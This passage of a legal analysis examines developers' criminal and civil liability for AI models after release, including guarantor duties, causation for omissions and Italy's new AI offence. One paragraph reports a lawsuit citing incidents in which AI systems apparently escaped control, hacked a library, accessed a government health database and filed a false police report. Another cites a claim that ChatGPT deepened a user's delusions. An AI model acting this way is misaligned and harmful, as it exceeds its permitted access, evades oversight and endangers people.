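In April 1999 a train on Wuppertal's suspension railway struck a metal clamp that workers had left on the track and fell into the river, killing five people. Ruling on the accident in *4 StR 289/01* (2002), the Bundesgerichtshof held that a guarantor's duty lasts until the danger has ended, even if others share it. Sharing the task can change what each person has to do, but workers can rely on a colleague to remove the danger only if the work was clearly divided.

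A provider can end the danger from a hosted model by switching it off. It can't do this with published weights, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists as a risk in its own right, so announcing that an open-weight model is "retired" changes little. A developer that stops answering emails about the model but leaves the file on its page is still adding to the danger by distributing it, and no longer provides useful support.

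A duty can also end when its holder can no longer do anything to prevent the harm, or when someone else has effectively taken over. In the ice case, the owner could leave the gritting to the contractor only as long as he had reason to think she was doing it. If he had seen that the path was icy, he would have had to act again.

Time limits end claims, not duties. Under the new Directive, a victim has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Whatever they knew, the claim expires ten years after the manufacturer put the product on the market, or twenty-five years for injuries that take a long time to show, unless they have already sued. A substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product, so the ten years may never run out for a hosted model that its provider keeps changing, but they will for weights left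 unchanged since their release.

In German criminal law, the five-year time limit for prosecuting negligent killing or negligent bodily injury starts only when the victim dies or is hurt. A manager who carelessly approved a release in 2027 could in principle face a charge over an injury in 2040, when the patient could no longer claim under the Directive. The patient could still sue under German negligence law, where claims for bodily injury can remain open for up to thirty years.

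### When people leave and companies change hands

Schünemann found it absurd to base a producer's duty on earlier conduct, because staff change. A manager who joined the leather spray company after the sale had done nothing dangerous, so he would have no duty, while a pensioner who had approved the sale would keep his for life. The Bundesgerichtshof answered that someone who joins a business and takes over a predecessor's tasks normally takes over the predecessor's guarantor position too. A person who leaves keeps the position but need only do what an outsider can still do.

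If the Munich company's head of safety resigns, her successor therefore becomes responsible for the faults of models released years earlier. He should ask for the open injury reports on his first day. After resigning, she can no longer order a block or write to customers. If she hears that the company is ignoring a deadly fault she knew about, she can still write to her successor and, if he does nothing, to the authorities. German law protects former employees who report crimes in this way, so it will often be reasonable to expect her to do so.

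If a company's shares are sold, the company keeps all its duties, although new managers may have to carry them out. If a buyer instead takes only the model, the servers and the customer list, the buyer controls the hosted service and must deal with its dangers from that day. Old copies of the weights can easily be overlooked in such a sale. If the contract does not mention them and the buyer does nothing about them, the seller keeps its duty to warn. Whatever the contract says, the seller remains liable under the Directive for the products it released itself.

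When a German company becomes insolvent, a court usually appoints an administrator, who takes control of its property. The administrator decides whether the chat service keeps running and must make sure it does not injure people. The directors must still tell the administrator about the faults they know of. Patients who were injured before the insolvency normally share what is left with the other creditors, so they may receive only a fraction of their claim. If the administrator keeps a dangerous service going, anyone it then injures should generally be paid before those creditors, because the administrator's own conduct caused their claims.

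Insolvency does not undo a breach of duty. In the ice case, the contractor had become insolvent and a lower court had dismissed the tenant's suit as pointless, but the Bundesgerichtshof allowed it because it was not yet certain that she would be released from her debts. A company, however, normally ceases to exist once insolvency proceedings end, and its duty to warn about old copies ends with it. The AI Act deals with a small part of this problem. A provider of a high-risk system must keep its documentation for ten years, and member states must decide how it remains available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt. The Directive allows, but does not require, states to set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody solvent to sue.

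### One model from release to retirement

Suppose the Munich company releases a commercial model on 1 February 2027, as a chat service and as downloadable weights. The table covers the ten years after release.

| Date | What happens | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The company releases the model. | The Munich company, for both forms |
| 3 May 2027 | A hospital starts running a downloaded copy for its patients. | The hospital, for its copy; the Munich company must still warn it of faults |
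| 9 September 2027 | Someone reports to a platform a version that an anonymous user has trained to make abuse images. | The platform, which must remove that version; the uploader remains liable |
| 31 March 2028 | The company's head of safety leaves, and a successor starts the next day. | The successor; the former head only as far as an outsider can |
| 2 October 2028 | A Hamburg company buys the model and the servers and agrees to handle reports about old copies. | The Hamburg company; the Munich company must check that it does so and forward any reports |
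| 30 June 2030 | The Hamburg company closes the chat service and takes the weights off its page. | The Hamburg company, for warnings about old copies; the hospital, for its own |
| 15 January 2032 | The Hamburg company, by now insolvent, ceases to exist. | The hospital; the Munich company, if it learns of a danger |
| 1 February 2037 | Ten years have passed since the release. | The hospital, while it uses its copy |

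The entry for January 2032 is the most debatable. The Munich company could argue that it handed over the duty properly in 2028 and has had nothing to do with the model since. But it was entitled to leave the warnings to the Hamburg company only while that company could give them. If a doctor writes to the Munich company in March 2032 about a fatal combination of medicines, it has no one to forward the letter to. It may have no engineers left who know the model, and nobody could expect it to produce a corrected version. It could still tell the hospital, whose name it has on file, and ask platforms to put a warning on the remaining copies.

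If a patient at the hospital is injured in 2033 because of a fault that was in the weights from the beginning, she can claim from the Munich company under the Directive, even though it sold the model five years earlier. She may also claim from the hospital if it was careless. After 1 February 2037 the claim against the company will normally have expired, assuming courts count from the day the file went online and not from the hospital's download in May. The hospital must still monitor its copy, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous, until it deletes the file.

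## Proving that the failure to act caused the harm

A manager who had a duty to act and did nothing is responsible for an injury only if acting would have prevented it. For a positive act, a court asks whether the harm would have happened without it, but for an omission the court has to ask what would have happened if the manager had acted. Nobody can observe that outcome, because the recall or the warning never took place. In the Essen bank case there was an answer, from a medical report, and it favoured the customers who had walked past.

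### How certain a court must be

Under the German test, which the Bundesgerichtshof stated in its leather spray judgment, an omission causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred had the person done what the duty required. Courts traditionally ask for a probability "bordering on certainty". The Bundesgerichtshof held that this phrase describes only how firmly the judge must be convinced of the link, and that the link itself must be as close as for a positive act.

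Many scholars, including Roxin, consider it enough that the required act would have considerably reduced the risk. Schünemann accepts this standard for products, although he denied that producers have any criminal duty to recall them. The court noted that German case law had not followed these scholars.

Suppose the Munich company discovers a fault and stays silent, and old copies of its model then injure 100 patients. A public warning would have saved 28 of them, but nobody can tell which. Under the strict standard the managers are not responsible for any of the injuries, because for each patient the warning would probably have changed nothing. Under the rival theory they may be responsible for all 100, including the 72 whom the warning would not have saved. The strict standard is better for offences of causing a particular injury, because criminal courts must resolve doubts in favour of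 the accused. Its drawback is that managers are safest doing nothing when a warning has only a modest chance of working.

German law reduces this drawback for intentional offences. A manager who knew of the danger and accepted that patients would be hurt can be guilty of attempted bodily injury by omission, which does not require proof that the warning would have worked. A merely careless manager cannot be guilty of an attempt. In England and the United States, a person suing for compensation normally has to show only that the required act would more likely than not have prevented the injury.

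### The three stages of the recall

The leather spray court split the hypothetical question into three: whether the managers would have ordered the recall, whether it would have reached the dealer in time, and whether the dealer would have obeyed it, so that the customer never received the can.

The Mainz court had answered the questions about the dealers after hearing evidence on how long a recall takes and how the people involved would have behaved. The appeal judges could review those findings only for legal errors and found none. Some scholars doubted that anyone could prove such things, but the appeal court replied that only the evidence in this case mattered. It did correct the timetable by adding the time needed to call a management meeting, because no manager could order a recall alone. Even with that delay, a recall would have prevented the earliest of the injuries.

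The court found it harder to determine whether the managers would have ordered the recall. Each could say that the others would have outvoted him, and the court could not rule this out. It still upheld their convictions, reasoning that every manager who fails to push for a recall helps cause the failure to order one. The chemistry director's lawyer objected that when people cause a result only through their combined contributions, each can be guilty only of an attempt. The court answered that this is true only where the others' contributions make events depart substantially from what the person had in mind, which is a question of intent, not causation.

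The court's approach resolves doubts only about what colleagues who share the duty would have done. The dealers were outsiders with no part in the decision, so the prosecution had to prove how they would have behaved.

### The same stages for an update and for a warning

Suppose that the Munich company's managers learn in September that the model approves a dangerous combination of medicines but do nothing, and someone is injured in October. The missing measure is a block on such questions for the chat service and a warning for the weights. The percentages in the table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages went well.

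| Who runs the model | Managers approve the measure | It arrives in time | It works, or the operator obeys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself, as a chat service | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| A health app whose operator's address the company has | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| A health app the company has never heard of | 99% | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| A criminal, on his own computer | 99% | 90% | 1% | about 1% |

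The table only shows where the doubts come from. Courts do not multiply percentages, and German law sets no numerical threshold for "bordering on certainty". For the chat service, no outsider has to cooperate, and the company can test most of what remains uncertain by running the patient's logged question through the filter to see whether it is blocked. The managers also cannot rely on the 1 per cent chance that their colleagues would have refused. Often a prosecutor will not need to prove these stages, because a company whose service keeps giving a known bad answer harms people by a positive act.

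For the app whose operator the company knows, 85 per cent would be enough for compensation in an American court but probably not for a conviction in Germany. However, a judge there could be convinced if the operator had installed every earlier correction within two days and testifies that it would have installed this one. For the unknown app, the prosecution has no operator to call as a witness, and even a claimant in a civil court would fail.

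The Tumbler Ridge families must similarly show that OpenAI's leaders could have approved a report, that it would have reached the Canadian police, and that the police would have stopped an attack that was still eight months away. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist did tell the police, who questioned Poddar and let him go.

### A user's crime and a model from somewhere else

A user's free decision to commit a crime can prevent a duty from arising. If a duty exists anyway, the decision makes causation harder to prove. Under German law, the attack on the hospital would not stop the developer's earlier carelessness from counting as a cause of the death, but a court might still refuse to attribute the death to the developer. If the claim is that the developer failed to warn after release, causation is hard to prove because a warning does not deter someone who wants to do harm.

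English and American courts ask whether the crime broke the chain of causation between the failure to act and the harm. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid thought that another person's act breaks the chain unless that act was very likely, and boys escaping from an island would probably take a boat. On this test, a developer that knows only that a few of its millions of users are criminals has a stronger defence than one whose staff have read a particular user's plans for a crime.

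Developers will also argue that the criminal would have used another model. The leather spray defendants similarly argued that customers might have bought the same kind of spray elsewhere and fallen ill anyway, but the court called this legally irrelevant. The rule carries over to a patient who might otherwise have asked a different chatbot, and it also fits a charge that the company supplied a dangerous model. A gun dealer who knowingly arms a murderer is not excused because the murderer could have bought the gun at another shop. If the availability of rival models were an excuse, no laboratory would be responsible for the harm once several offered equally dangerous models.

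The leather spray rule less clearly helps a prosecutor who charges a company with failing to withdraw a file. Suppose the company leaves a dangerous model on its page, twenty other sites hold identical copies, and an attacker looking for that model downloads it from the company. The defence would argue that an omission matters only if the missing act would have prevented the harm, and that a determined attacker would have got the file from another site. The defence has the better argument, because the spray customers, unlike the attacker, were not looking for a harmful product. But if the company knew what was in the file, the prosecutor could charge it with distributing the model, which is a positive act.

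### Unexplained answers and several careless firms

Kızılırmak describes the opacity of AI systems as a serious obstacle to linking someone's conduct to the harm. Developers often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer. But the leather spray court did not need to know which substance had made people ill, because the illnesses and recoveries followed a similar course, animals exposed to the same formulas suffered similar lung damage, and the Mainz judges had excluded other causes. It did not matter that few customers fell ill compared with the number of cans sold, or that the company had sold the products for years without such complaints.

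A court could treat a model in the same way. Suppose experts put the patient's logged question to a stored copy of the faulty version 1,000 times and it approves the combination 300 times, while the corrected version never does. Nobody would then have to identify the parameters responsible. The evidence is weaker if the app kept no logs, because the model can answer the same question safely one time and dangerously the next. The court would also have to rule out that the patient would have taken the painkiller without asking anyone, as many people do.

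Several firms may have been careless at once. The Munich company sent no warning, the platform ignored a doctor's report, and the app business tested nothing. Each can claim that the others would have ignored whatever it did. The rule for outvoted managers does not quite fit, because these firms never had to decide anything together. It would still be reasonable to stop a firm from relying on a guess that another would have broken its duty, since otherwise one firm's carelessness would protect the others. In a criminal trial, however, that would be a presumption against the accused, and a German court might well refuse to make it.

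### Presumptions in civil cases

Civil law can use presumptions more freely. Under Article 10 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the injured person must in principle prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court must presume the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. An example is severe bleeding after a chatbot has approved a painkiller for somebody on blood thinners.

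Under a further rule, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, a claimant in a case about an AI system does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make proof difficult. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

If published weights were already faulty on the day of release, the Directive helps the patient more than a presumption does. She only has to link her injury to the faulty model, without proving that a later warning would have reached the app, so the 28 per cent in the table no longer matters.

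A negligence claim about a missing warning depends partly on whether the warning would have reached the user and whether the user would have heeded it. German courts often presume in the claimant's favour that a user would have heeded a clear warning, and several American states do the same, but the claimant still has to show that the warning would have arrived. Italy has gone further. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that a new decree presumes a causal link between a breach of duty and the damage in civil cases. In the draft, the breach had to concern a duty under the EU's AI Act, and the strength of the presumption depended on the system's risk class. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but announced in its programme for 2025 that it would withdraw the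 proposal.

California's AB 316, which LASST invokes against OpenAI, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. It prevents defendants from arguing that the system's autonomy was an intervening cause of the harm. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others, so a developer could cite the user's crime or argue that a warning might not have prevented the harm.

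Claimants now have plenty of material to argue that harm was foreseeable. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack and a list of other incidents that companies were reportedly investigating afterwards, including an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents make it hard for a developer to call the next escape unforeseeable. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects jurors to go further and treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

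Showing that a harm was foreseeable doesn't prove causation, because the safeguard that the claimant says was missing might not have prevented it. The nonprofits largely avoid this problem by asking only for an injunction. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit where it is harder to avoid. A man alleges that a lack of safeguards led ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide. He will probably have to show that a particular safeguard, such as ending the conversation, would have changed what happened. Since OpenAI hosts the model and may still have the conversations, he is better placed to show this than anyone harmed by a downloaded copy.

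### Punishing the omission itself

Criminal courts cannot presume causation against an accused. Legislators can avoid the problem by punishing the missing safeguard, whether or not anybody is hurt.

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 instructed the government to create offences for failing to take safety measures in AI systems. Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the draft that reached parliament in June. The draft adds an Article 437-bis to the penal code, next to an older offence of failing to install equipment that prevents workplace accidents. The new offence covers people who design, train, produce, market or professionally use a high-risk AI system without adequate technical measures or human oversight to prevent changes in how it functions.

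Nobody has to be injured, but the omission must create a concrete danger. The draft provided for one to five years in prison for endangering a person's life or safety, and two to eight for endangering the public or the security of the state. Carelessness is punishable only if it is gross, and then the sentence is lower. The government has since issued the decree as Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* lists the new article as part of it, but the final penalties may differ from the draft. Companies can also be liable for the offence, according to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*.

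An Italian prosecutor therefore has to prove only that the missing measure led to a danger, not how an injury would have been avoided. But the offence covers only high-risk systems. A general-purpose model does not become one until somebody puts it to a high-risk use, so a hospital that sorts emergency patients with the Munich company's chat service could commit the offence more easily than the company itself. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so it is uncertain how much the Italian offence covers until then.

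In Germany, the criminal law scholar Eric Hilgendorf has proposed punishing anyone who markets a dangerous product without adequate safety measures, but only if somebody is then injured or suffers significant property damage. This harm would be what German lawyers call an objective condition of punishability. The prosecutor must show that it happened, but not that the accused intended or foresaw it, or that proper tests would have prevented it. Kızılırmak compares the proposal to the offence of driving while unfit, which a drunk driver commits even if he gets home safely. An alternative draft of the Criminal Code from 1971 would have imposed up to five years in prison for selling mass-produced medicines without a testing agency's approval, whether or not they made anyone ill. Supporters of that approach cited the Contergan trial as evidence that offences requiring proof of injury can fail.

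Kızılırmak finds the proposal pragmatic but has several reservations. Companies might treat safety as a checklist and leave the thinking to inspectors. The offence would not cover individuals outside any company who build harmful bots and spread them online, and the threat of prosecution might discourage useful products. Legislators would also have to decide which harms count, for instance whether a loss of privacy should. Since criminal law is supposed to be a last resort, Ibold would prefer administrative fines on companies that break the AI Act's technical standards. The injury condition also makes prosecution depend partly on luck, because if two companies release equally untested models, only the one whose user gets hurt would face a charge.

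The proposal has a more basic limitation for duties after release, because it punishes marketing a product. A manager who released a well-tested model and ignored injury reports six months later would not commit the offence. A proposal from Singapore fits his case better. In 2018 a committee reviewing the penal code suggested punishing anyone who knowingly fails to take reasonable steps when a computer program in their care is likely to injure people. The committee saw no immediate need to legislate, and a later Singaporean report preferred offences written for specific high-risk situations.

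Under the committee's wording, a program is in someone's care if they have lawful authority to use it, stop its use or direct how it is used. The Munich company has that authority over its chat service, so a manager who left a known danger in place could be guilty before anyone was hurt. If a hospital downloaded a copy a year ago, the hospital has authority over that copy. The company's silence about it would probably not be an offence, even if a single email would have prevented the harm.
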